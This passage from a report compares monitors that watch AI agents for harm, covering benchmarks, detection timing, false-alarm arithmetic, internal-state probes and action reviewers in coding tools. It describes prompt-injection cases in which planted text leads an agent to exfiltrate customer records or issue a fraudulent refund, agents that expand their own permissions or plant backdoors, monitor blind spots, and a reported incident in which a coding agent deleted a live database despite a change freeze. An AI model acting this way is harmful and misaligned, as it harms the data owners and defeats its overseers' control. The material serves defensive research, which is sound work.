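| *StepSafe*, 8 billion parameters | 78.3% | 25.2% | 54.4 |
| *StepSafe*, 4 billion parameters | 72.4% | 20.0% | 53.0 |
| StepGuard | 67.3% | 21.5% | 46.2 |
| AgentDoG | 91.8% | 58.7% | 34.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 95.3% | 65.3% | 30.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 24.4% | 51.3% | −7.6 |

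Both versions have a higher J than any other open monitor in the test, though Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do better without special training. AgentDoG and ShieldAgent stop more harmful runs than the other monitors, but only by flagging most of the safe runs too. Qwen3Guard's results show why timing needs its own measure. It flagged 43.7% of harmful runs, but only 24.4% in time. For most of the other monitors, the two figures differ by no more than 2.3 percentage points.

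The researchers also paired harmful and safe runs of the same task. The smaller version judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of 327 pairs, up from 36.4% before training. The staged rewards affected timing more than overall detection. Without the initial training on example verdicts, a model trained with staged rewards placed the first stop exactly at the boundary in 30.7% of harmful runs, compared with 26.5% for one trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward. The two had almost the same J.

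On 1,260 harmful trajectories in which the agent acted before the harmful action, the larger version first intervened exactly at that action in 29.3% of cases, earlier in about 60%, and not at all in 10.9%. The paper counts an intervention two or more steps ahead as too early, on the grounds that it stops unrelated work or reflects a false alarm. In a harmful run, though, such an intervention also prevents the harm. It shows foresight rather than luck if the risk was already visible, but the paper doesn't score this because it treats the position of the first signal as too subjective.

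The tests have other limits. Language models produced and checked the timing labels, without human annotators. The trajectories are short, with few actions before the harm, so they provide little evidence about attacks that develop over hours. The researchers replayed recordings, so no agent answered the monitor's questions or looked for another route after a refusal. A safe run counts as undisturbed if the monitor raises no alarm, whether or not the agent would have finished its task.

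### Placing the landmarks on the sales report

The labelling instructions in *StepSafe* require the first signal to be an action by the agent that shows concrete preparation for the harm. Reading the planted text, step 1, does not qualify, because a good agent might read the text and ignore it. Finding the credential, step 2, could qualify if the monitor has also seen the planted text, because the agent is now doing what the text asked. A monitor that sees only tool names would have no evidence of the harm until a later step.

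The boundary depends on what the company has allowed. If the agent isn't allowed to use the customer database, opening it at step 3 breaks the rules. If the report needs customer figures, opening the database is fine and the boundary moves to step 4, where the agent sends the records to the outside address. If the company has never written down which data the report needs, neither the company nor its monitor can place the boundary.

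The last preventable step depends on the response. *StepSafe* places it at the harmful action itself, since a monitor that reads actions in advance can block that one too. For a monitor that only watches, it comes earlier. Suppose the agent takes a step every 20 seconds and the monitor raises its alarm as the step happens:

| Response | Time it takes | Latest step at which an alarm helps |
|---|---|---|
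| The mail system holds the message until the monitor has checked it | No race with the agent | Step 4: sends the records |
| Software pauses the agent | 15 seconds | Step 3: opens the database |
| A second model confirms the alarm, then software pauses the agent | 35 seconds | Step 2: finds the credential |
| An employee reads the alert and pauses the agent | 10 minutes | None |

Adding a second model might reduce false pauses, but it also delays the response so much that alarms at step 3 become useless. If alerts go to an employee instead, no alarm in this run comes early enough to help, unless the company slows something down. Before improving detection at a step, an overseer should therefore check that an alarm there leaves enough time to stop the agent before the harmful action.

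### Delay and undo as substitutes for early detection

*Path Analysis (2011)*, a training exercise from Sandia, shows how response time and delay can move the critical detection point. An intruder plans to blow up plutonium stored in a reactor building. When the guards need 146 seconds to respond, the critical detection point is the intruder's run to the building, and the chance of interruption is 0.54. If the guards need only 90 seconds, the point moves to the building's vehicle doors and the chance rises to 0.88. Two extra minutes of delay at the plutonium move the point to the last door and raise the chance to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to a fence that the intruder climbs early on then leaves the chance at 0.99.

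Delay can substitute for early detection in the invented EASI example too. If the company holds outgoing messages long enough that an alarm at any of the three steps has a 0.95 chance of a timely response, it stops 91% of attacks instead of 50%, with the same detectors. To match that without the delay, it would have to raise its chance of recognising the planted text from 0.3 to 0.94, which would probably cause many more false alarms.

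In the sales example, the mail system could hold messages to new recipients for 30 minutes. The employee who needs ten minutes could then act on an alarm at any step, including the one that sends the message. The delay uses none of the review budget, and a quarterly report can usually wait half an hour. Delays work poorly for an agent that answers customers in a live chat, where replies can't wait that long, and for long tasks with many outside actions, where the waits add up.

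An undo window has a similar effect, except that the agent's action takes effect immediately and the company can reverse it for a limited time. How well this works depends on the harm. The stolen credential in the sales example could lead to at least three:

| Harm | What gives the company more time | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting customer records | Keeping deleted records for 30 days | Disruption until someone restores them |
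| Altering customer records | Keeping earlier versions | Decisions people made using the false figures |
| Sending customer records outside | Delaying the message before it leaves | Anything after the recipient has a copy |

Partnership on AI's list of irreversible actions includes data deletion, but a company can often make deletion reversible by keeping a copy. The harmful step is then permanently deleting that copy. That step is easier to guard because agents delete records all the time but have little reason to destroy backups. This protection works only if the agent can't shorten the retention period or empty the backup store without approval.

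An undo window must also last longer than detection and response combined. Thirty days of backups will not help if nobody notices the altered records until an audit three months later. Late monitoring is still necessary, but it can be slower and happen after the action.

Some harms can be neither delayed nor undone. A leak can't be reversed once someone has read the secret, and an agent might leak records a few at a time in ordinary-looking replies, so that no single message is worth holding for review. An agent might also start a program on an outside server, where the company can't delay or reverse what the program does. Starting the program does no harm itself, but it is the last step the company can prevent. To prevent such harms, the company has to recognise the danger from earlier steps.

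## Measuring how well harm can be recognised before it happens

In most tests of monitors, the monitor sees a complete run and judges whether it was harmful. These tests provide little evidence of whether it can recognise danger from the steps that lead up to the harm, while each step still looks like ordinary work. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this. In their results, monitors range from nearly as good as people to worse than guessing, partly because the amount of evidence in the early steps varies widely between tests.

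### How promptly monitors notice a violation

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests when monitors raise the alarm, using 9,429 coding-agent runs. Language models wrote these runs, each 3 to 20 steps long, from 127 incident patterns. Some patterns came from agents the researchers had observed, and others from public catalogues of attacks and AI failures. In the harmful runs, an agent steals data, expands its own permissions, hijacks computing power, tampers with software that others will install, destroys something or leaves itself a hidden way back in. Each harmful run has a clean counterpart with the same task, and a label marks the step at which the agent first goes wrong.

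The benchmark has three measures of timing:

- **The early intervention rate** covers only the harmful runs that a monitor flags. It is the share in which the first alarm comes at the first violation or up to three steps later.
- **The intervention gap** is the average number of steps from the first violation to the first alarm. A negative gap means that alarms tend to come before the violation.
- **Tokens saved** is the share of the run's text, from the first violation onward, that the agent had not yet acted on when the alarm came.

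Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 216 new runs, 108 harmful and 108 clean, from incident patterns that were not used to develop the monitors. Each monitor saw one proposed action at a time, before the agent carried it out.

| Monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Early intervention rate | Gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini with safety instructions | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 |
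| 847 fixed text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 |
| 23 types of rule about files, networks, processes and data | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 |
| Text patterns first, then GPT-4.1-mini for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 |

The text patterns flag 86.1% of harmful runs but also 77.8% of clean ones, so an alarm is weak evidence that a run is harmful. Their early intervention rate is no better than the 24% that a monitor would get by flagging every run at a random step. Their first alarm comes five steps before the violation on average because they match commands that occur in all kinds of work. The combined monitor has the same weakness because it checks the patterns first when deciding whether to raise an alarm.

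GPT-4.1-mini usually raises an alarm at the exact step where the agent goes wrong, but it is slower with some types of harm. All its detections of destructive actions came within the three-step window, compared with 78% for data theft and 72% for agents that widened their own permissions. The last two types are the closest to the sales report example.

These results don't show whether a monitor can recognise harmless-looking precursors. Felicia and colleagues count any alarm before the first violation as false, even if the monitor has correctly worked out what is coming, so such alarms don't raise the early intervention rate. They also checked that the steps before the violation contained nothing detectably wrong. The results therefore measure how promptly a monitor reacts once an agent has broken a rule. A prompt reaction can still be early enough if the first violation, such as opening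 the customer database without permission, is only a precursor to something worse. But if the first violation is the deletion of a database, an alarm three steps later counts as early intervention even though it is too late to prevent the deletion.

The headline figures may also be optimistic. Felicia and colleagues ran the same GPT-4.1-mini monitor on a larger set of 1,278 runs, based on the incident patterns they had used during development. Its recall was 62%, its false alarm rate 36.4% and its early intervention rate 59%. The text patterns had a false alarm rate of 18.6% on the same set. They explain that the clean runs in this set were unusually hard for the model and unusually easy for the patterns. This could explain the model's false alarms, but not why it missed so many more of the harmful runs.

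On the larger set, the model's early intervention rate also fell as runs got longer, from 71% for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 47% for runs of 15 to 20. Many real agents run for far more than 20 steps.

### Predicting harm from the steps that lead up to it

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a monitor only the steps before the first openly unethical one and tests whether it can predict how the run will end. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes the criteria, adjusts the weights in the scoring scheme and discusses how well applicants fit particular professors. Each step is normal, but together they make it easier to favour candidates chosen in advance.

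The researchers had GPT-5-mini write 1,000 trajectories of 5 to 10 steps in matched ethical and unethical versions. The trajectories cover academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Another round of editing removed giveaway phrases such as "frame as" from the early steps.

The score is F1, which combines recall and precision in one number between 0 and 1. Half of the trajectories are unethical, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.667, and a useful monitor has to score higher. The table averages the scores over the five subjects.

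| Monitor | Sees every step before the unethical act | Sees only the first 40% of those steps |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | – |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.796 | 0.27 |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 | 0.04 |
| *Flagging everything* | *0.667* | *0.667* |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3Guard, best version | 0.261 | 0.15 |

When shown all the preparatory steps, the better models have some ability to predict harm, but they make different kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the unethical runs. Gemma missed only 14%, but if 8% of runs were unethical, about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. People's lead over the models is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers discarded annotators who scored below 0.3.

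Most of the useful evidence appears late in a run. When the open models saw only the first 40% of the preparatory steps, they classified nearly every run as ethical. GPT-4o was an exception. Oddly, it did better when it saw fewer steps, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Qwen3Guard is a model built to detect unsafe content. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored at least 0.70 in every subject when the unethical act was included, but averaged 0.22 without it. A guard model that recognises harmful actions may therefore miss the preparations for them.

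The researchers also read the written reasoning behind the missed cases. The models mostly erred by trusting anything that looked like a formal procedure and by judging each step separately instead of considering the steps' combined effect. Extra reasoning did not help. The version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering scored 0.588, well below the version that answers directly.

How far this applies to real agents depends on how much their early steps reveal about the harm that follows. The training pairs in *StepSafe* contain no clue before the boundary. The early steps in *PreAct-Bench* always contain one, because the instructions to GPT-5-mini required them to advance a hidden aim. The sales report agent could resemble either case, depending on whether the monitor has seen the planted text.

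### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also do harm when nobody has attacked them and they have no hidden aim. For example, an agent might skip a confirmation and send private notes to the wrong person. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 trajectories, averaging 24 steps, for studying such cases.

One test imitated live monitoring by mixing 400 risky runs, cut just after the first risky action, with 400 partial safe runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 on complete runs but 64 on the partial ones. Its detailed scores imply that it recognised about 40% of the risky partial runs and wrongly flagged 6% or 7% of the safe ones. Specialised guard models mostly did little better than chance.

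This result is much worse than the 95.4% recall in *StepShield*, even though the monitor could see the step that went wrong in both tests. This is probably because an agent's mistake is harder to notice than a deliberate violation. An agent that installs a backdoor does something its task never calls for, while one that forgets to check a recipient does almost exactly what it should. For mistakes of this kind, requiring confirmation before the agent sends the message may be more reliable than expecting a monitor to notice the missing check.

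### Updating the estimate after every step

A monitor can update its estimate of the danger as the agent works, rather than judging a partial run only once. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains such a monitor. A separate language model processes the run, and the monitor takes that model's internal signals as input. It compares each step with a learned collection of recurring patterns. A small network with a memory then tracks how these patterns change and estimates the probability that the run will turn out unsafe.

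The training data labelled whole runs but not individual steps, so Li and colleagues trained the monitor to keep its estimate low throughout safe runs and let it rise over the course of unsafe ones. They gave little weight to the first steps of an unsafe run, because those steps often contain no evidence of harm yet.

The results below are for ATBench, one of the benchmarks they used. The last column shows how well a monitor's estimates separate unsafe runs from safe ones while the runs are still in progress. A score of 50 is no better than chance.

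| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged by the end | Unsafe runs flagged before the end | Separation of partial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACES*, reading with Qwen3 4B | 93.9% | 47.5% | 82.2 |
| *TRACES*, reading with Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 41.4% | 77.9 |
| AgentDoG, Llama version | 73.7% | 54.5% | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 54.5% | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, asked for a verdict | 100% | 53.7% | 50.0 |

*TRACES* is far better than the other monitors at ranking unfinished runs by how dangerous they are. But it flags only about half of the unsafe runs before they end, and some of those alarms may come after the harm, since an agent can keep working after causing it. Its estimates may be more useful for choosing which runs to examine more closely than for stopping agents.

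The bottom row shows why an early detection rate means little by itself. Qwen3 4B labelled every complete run unsafe and could not separate safe partial runs from unsafe ones at all, but it flagged more of the unsafe runs before the end than *TRACES* did.

In other tests, too, prediction improves as the harm gets closer. *JANUS* (2026) limited a guard to the first part of each run and measured how often attacks succeeded across three benchmarks. The average success rate was 28.0% when the guard saw the first quarter of the run, 17.5% with half, 12.1% with three-quarters and 7.2% with all of it.

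In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast whether an agent's next action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Several models recognised far fewer of the risky actions when forecasting beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most actions are harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also let the forecasts block actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra as both agent and forecaster, the safety score on office-style digital tasks rose from 72.5 to 78.3, while the task completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. Across four models, blocking used an average of 6.3 times as many tokens per task. In an experiment with a different model, they reversed the forecasts, so that safe actions looked dangerous and dangerous ones looked safe. The safety score was 90.1, higher than with the real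 forecasts, but the completion score was 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a gain in safety is evidence of foresight only if the agent also finishes its work.

### Whether internal activity reveals a coming action

A language model produces many internal signals as it reads and writes. If these signals differ between harmful and harmless actions before the agent acts, a probe could detect the difference and flag the run before the agent has written anything suspicious. This would be the earliest oversight possible within a run.

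Fomin, David and LeVi reported three negative results in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. They measured some by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

- **A coding model from the Qwen family.** One pattern of activity separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the original with an AUC of 1.000. But it did not cross its alarm threshold in any of 143 contexts just before the model's turn, or in any of 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe trajectory.
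- **Llama 3.1 8B.** Probes identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801, and was right only 5.1 percentage points more often than someone who always guessed the commonest outcome. Probes trained on one subject gave no benefit on another in five of six combinations.
- **Gemma 3 27B.** In a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, signals associated with emotions made sense as descriptions of the situation. But when two versions of the scenario began with the same text, the signals were indistinguishable until the texts diverged.

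The Gemma result points to a limit that a better probe can't remove, because a model's internal activity depends on what it has read so far. Before the sales report agent opens the file with the planted text, nothing has led it to send out customer records, so a probe can't predict from its activity that it will later do so.

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) obtained much better results on a different task. They gave complete trajectories to a general-purpose language model and trained probes on its internal signals to classify each trajectory as safe or unsafe. Across six benchmarks, their best version averaged 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the strongest open guard model.

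The same study also found that guard models do so badly because the right information is present in their internal activity but doesn't reach their answers. In one test, pairs of runs had identical messages and actions and differed only in the description of the tool the agent used, which made the action safe in one run and unsafe in the other. The guards' verdicts on these pairs were no better than chance, but their internal signals ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

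These findings are compatible with the negative ones because they concern a different model. Jiao and Anderson's probes read the activity of a separate model as it looks at a finished run, whereas Fomin and colleagues wanted to know what a model was about to do. *TRACES* also uses a separate model, but on unfinished runs. Such probes can make a monitor faster and more accurate without revealing anything about the agent's own plans. They also suit a company that rents its agent from a developer and has no access to the agent's internal activity, because the company can run the separate model itself.

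Some evidence suggests that probes can also predict future behaviour. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* took a probe reading at every word fragment as models reasoned towards an answer. The change in readings over the course of the reasoning distinguished future behaviours better than any single reading. Such probes may work less well on unfamiliar tasks. When Jiao and Anderson tested their probes on benchmarks absent from the training data, the average score fell from 86.2 to 65.7, only a little above the best guard model's 61.1.

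### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Recall and the false alarm rate describe the monitor. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are harmful:

```
                         recall × base rate
precision = -----------------------------------------------------------
            recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)
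```

In the main *StepShield* test set, 8.1% of runs are harmful. At that base rate, the GPT-4.1-mini monitor's recall of 95.4% and false alarm rate of 5.6% mean that about 60% of the runs it flags are harmful. With the recall and false alarm rate from the larger set of 1,278 runs, only 13% would be.

Far fewer than 8% of runs are likely to be harmful when a company's own agents do routine work. If the rate were one in 10,000, a million runs would include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor would flag about 95 of them. It would also flag about 56,000 of the 999,900 harmless runs, so only one alarm in roughly 590 would be correct. An employee who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 98 hours to find one harmful run.

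Felicia and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o4-mini, which caught fewer of the harmful runs but flagged only one of the 108 clean ones. The table shows how the precision of both monitors changes with the base rate.

| Share of runs that are harmful | GPT-4.1-mini (95.4% recall, 5.6% false alarms) | o4-mini (88% recall, 0.9% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% | 90% |
| 1% | 15% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 8.9% |
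| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 1.0% |

When harm is rare, a lower false alarm rate improves precision far more than higher recall does. Even perfect recall would leave GPT-4.1-mini's precision at 0.18% in the bottom row. Its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000 for half of its alarms there to be correct.

Existing benchmarks are much too small to confirm a rate that low. The 5.6% comes from six false alarms in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. An overseer would need to see about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a monitor's rate is below one in 10,000. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in *PreAct-Bench*, but a clean record over 1,000 harmless runs would still be consistent with a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, about 98% of its alarms would be false if one run in 10,000 were harmful.

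The estimates could also be too pessimistic, because the clean runs in *StepShield* use the same tasks as the harmful ones, and ordinary work may set off fewer alarms. A company can check this by running the monitor on its own past trajectories and counting the alarms. If harm is rare, nearly all of them will be false.

The company can also raise the base rate by choosing which runs the monitor reads. Suppose that one run in 100 is harmful among those in which the agent has read a file from an outsider and then opened a credential. If the company used GPT-4.1-mini only on these runs, the monitor's precision would rise from 0.17% to 15%. This assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same, which is optimistic because the harmless runs in this group also look more suspicious than most. Still, a precursor step can help the company decide which agents to watch more closely, even if it doesn't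 justify stopping them.

### False alarms add up over long runs

A monitor with a low false alarm rate per step can still flag a large share of harmless runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run of n steps raises no alarm is 0.99ⁿ. The monitor therefore flags about 39% of harmless runs with 50 steps and 87% of those with 200 steps.

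Errors are rarely independent. A monitor that tends to misjudge a particular kind of task may raise many false alarms in a few runs and none in the rest. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the share of 50-step runs it flags could range from 1%, if it flags every step in those runs, to 50%, if it never flags more than one step per run. An overseer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate for whole runs as well as for steps.

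Run length also matters when comparing published results. The 5.6% false-alarm rate in *StepShield* is per run, for runs averaging about 13 steps. If false alarms are independent from step to step, this corresponds to about 0.45% per step, and the same monitor would flag about 20% of harmless 50-step runs.

One remedy is to require more evidence before raising an alarm, such as two suspicious steps instead of one. If the monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with a 1% probability, independently of the others, this change reduces the share of harmless 50-step runs that raise an alarm from 39% to 9%. But the alarm then comes later, and the monitor misses any attack that has only one recognisable precursor.

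This accumulation is a bigger problem for early oversight than for late oversight, because an agent usually takes many more preparatory steps than consequential ones. Suppose a harmless run has 48 preparatory steps and two outgoing messages. With a 1% false alarm rate per step, a monitor that checks the preparatory steps flags about 38% of such runs, while one that checks only the messages flags about 2%. The early monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.04% per step to match that 2%.

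## Checking each consequential action just before it takes effect

An overseer can avoid many of these false alarms by checking only the consequential actions, not the preparatory steps. A monitor holds each consequential action just before it takes effect and judges it against the whole record so far. This is the strongest alternative to early oversight. The verdict always comes in time because the action is held until the monitor gives it, like the messages in the sales example.

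Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, define which actions need such a check. A boundary action is a fully specified message or tool call that is about to have at least one of these effects:

- It changes another system or sends information to someone.
- It creates, edits or deletes something that remains after the run.
- It delivers the final result.

*StepSafe* uses "boundary" differently, to mean the step that breaks the rules. In the sales example, sending the records and handing in the finished report are both boundary actions. Reading the planted text, finding the credential and opening the database change nothing, so the monitor doesn't decide whether to allow them. But all three are available to it when the agent tries to send the email. A hospital that counts opening patient records as the harm would have to add that action to the definition.

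### A test with 3,112 pending actions

Liu and colleagues tested monitors on runs by two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They collected 479 pairs of runs. In each pair, the agent did the same task twice, once normally and once with planted text that led it to take a harmful action while continuing the rest of its work.

The runs contain 3,112 boundary actions. A monitor should block 1,140 of them, because the planted text caused them and they advance the attacker's aim. It should allow the other 1,972. These include 471 ordinary actions in the attacked runs, so a monitor that blocks everything after the first suspicious sign scores badly.

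For each decision, the monitor receives the user's request, the agent's instructions and permissions, and every earlier message, tool call and result. It doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning or anything that happens afterwards. The runs average about 25 tool calls but only about three boundary actions, so a monitor that checks only boundary actions can examine each one much more closely with the same review budget.

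### Tracing each part of an action to its source

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), uses an ordinary language model with no extra training. It works in three stages:

1. PAA lists everything the agent has read and marks whether an outsider could have written it. Only the user's request and the agent's core instructions count as out of an outsider's reach. The model also extracts what the user asked for, with quotations from the request.
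2. The model splits the pending action into the parts that determine its effect, such as the recipient, the amount or a claim in a report. For each part, it looks for the source that supplied the content and the source that gave the agent a reason to include it. Ordinary code checks that the quoted passages really occur in the record.
3. If text within an outsider's reach influenced any part, the model judges whether the task justifies that influence and whether it makes a material difference. PAA blocks the action if a single part has an unjustified, material influence from a source that either steers the agent without authority or contradicts other evidence.

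Applied to the email in the sales example, the tracing might look like this:

| Part of the email | Source of the content | Source of the reason | Does the task justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Planted text | Planted text | No |
| Customer records | Customer database | Planted text | No |
| Sales summary | Sales files | User's request | Yes |

The customer records are genuine and come from the company's own database. The problem is the reason for sending them.

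In a harder real case, an agent was reconciling refunds when a tool result included a note saying that an earlier refund had never reached the customer. The agent confirmed that the order, amount and payee matched genuine records, then prepared another refund of $3,612.59. Copying the amount from the note was harmless, but the note was not a safe basis for paying again, and it conflicted with other records. PAA blocked the refund. A reviewer who saw only the payment would have found a real customer and a correct amount.

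The table compares PAA with two other monitors, all using Claude Sonnet 5. VIGIL checks an action against the user's stated intent, and ARGUS requires support from trusted sources. Neither evaluates final messages, which count as allowed in the first two columns of results. The last two columns cover only tool calls that all three can evaluate.

| Monitor | Agent | Recall, all actions | False blocks, all actions | Recall, shared tool calls | False blocks, shared tool calls |
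|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.9% | 7.0% |
| PAA | Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| ARGUS | Claude Code | 44.1% | 32.5% | 75.4% | 48.1% |
| ARGUS | Codex | 47.3% | 15.8% | 77.8% | 20.0% |
| VIGIL | Claude Code | 17.4% | 14.1% | 29.7% | 20.9% |
| VIGIL | Codex | 30.7% | 22.6% | 50.4% | 28.5% |

Much of PAA's lead in recall over ARGUS comes from the final messages. On the shared tool calls, the two differ more in false blocks than in recall. The lead also depends on the model. With GPT-5.5, PAA's recall on all Codex actions falls to 67.9%. On the shared Codex tool calls with that model, ARGUS catches more than PAA (90.4% against 77.3%) but also blocks far more harmless calls (38.7% against 14.5%).

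Liu and colleagues did not compare PAA with the simpler method of showing the same model the same record and asking for a verdict, so it is unclear how much of PAA's success comes from tracing sources. They also replayed recorded runs, so their results don't show what the agents would have done after an action was blocked.

Late checks, like early ones, can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. If one boundary action in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1.4% of PAA's blocks on Claude Code would be correct.

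### Collecting evidence early and deciding late

Liu and colleagues also tried a cruder rule, which blocks an action if text that an outsider could change influenced any part of it. The rule blocked between 84% and 100% of the actions that should have gone ahead, because honest agents read the same files, web pages and tool results. Contact with untrusted text is therefore a very poor reason to stop an agent, although it does show that the refund is fraudulent once the agent proposes it.

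An overseer can therefore choose when to collect evidence separately from when to act on it, though the debate over early and late oversight tends to merge the two questions. PAA collects evidence from the first step but doesn't decide until an action is ready to take effect. Two other recent guards show the effect of deciding at a different point.

*PROACT-Agent* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that decides earlier whether to intervene. It reads the updated record each time a tool returns a result, before the agent's model chooses its next step. It can prevent that next step but cannot undo the call that has just finished. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections in simulated banking, travel and office tasks, attacks succeeded in 2,173 of 10,439 cases (20.82%) without the guard and in 42 (0.40%) with it. The guard also stopped 7 of 97 clean runs.

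The low success rate has a less visible drawback, which is that an alarm ends the run even if the agent would have ignored the planted text. In a separate count of attacked runs, the guard stopped 7,432 at the first unsafe point, more than three times the number of attacks that succeeded without it. The two counts cover different sets of runs, but many of the stopped agents would probably have finished their work unharmed. Anyone who can plant text can also use such a guard to halt the agent. Jia and colleagues left attacks meant to halt the agent out of the main result, since ending the run may count as success for the attacker.

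In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small guard model to check each tool call before it runs. The same model also appeared in the *StepSafe* comparison. They trained it on pairs of runs that share a history and then diverge, one taking a dangerous action and the other a safe one. They also included harmless uses of the same tools, so that the guard wouldn't treat a tool's name as a sign of danger. A run that contains planted text can still count as safe if the agent handles that text correctly.

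| Benchmark | Attack success or malicious score, without and with the guard | Usefulness, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 → 1.2 | 89.7 → 90.7 |
| AgentDyn, with more open-ended tasks | 21.2 → 9.3 | 73.3 → 66.7 |
| AgentHarm, with harmful requests from users | 22.8 → 3.4 | 70.9 → 52.8 |

Zheng and colleagues' headline result, 77.3% fewer successful attacks with a 2.8-point loss of usefulness, is an average over only the first two benchmarks. On AgentHarm, the guarded agent completed about a quarter less of its harmless work. Another guard, ShieldAgent, cut the malicious score there to 1.3, but harmless task completion fell to 18.7. The AgentDojo results don't show whether *StepGuard* or *PROACT-Agent* works better, because the two tests used different agents and attacks.

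### Action reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents already check actions just before they take effect. At first, users had to approve commands one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless.

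Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, an AI reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting real systems may do better. Users also seem to pay more attention to rarer and larger decisions. When Claude Code asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

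OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer approves or denies its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

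OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, adds details of what the reviewer sees and when it gives up. The two products compare as follows:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Reading and searching files, editing files inside the project | Anything the sandbox already allows |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results |
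| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | About 0.9% of real requests |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overstepping, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Limit on repeated denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The error rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. The 17% is also based on only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 0.7% miss rate covers injections that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rises to 9.8%, though they consider many of those cases too minor to block.

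Auto mode first runs a quick yes-or-no check, which blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of the real cases of overstepping. A slower check then reviews the blocked calls. It cuts false blocks to 0.4% but also clears some dangerous calls, which raises misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, Auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

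Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result, but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 720 prompt injections on each of several models. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode, so this test gives little information about the reviewer. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review, though the sandbox may account for part of that drop.

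### Accidents with hardly any precursor

Late checks matter most when the agent already has everything it needs to do harm. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

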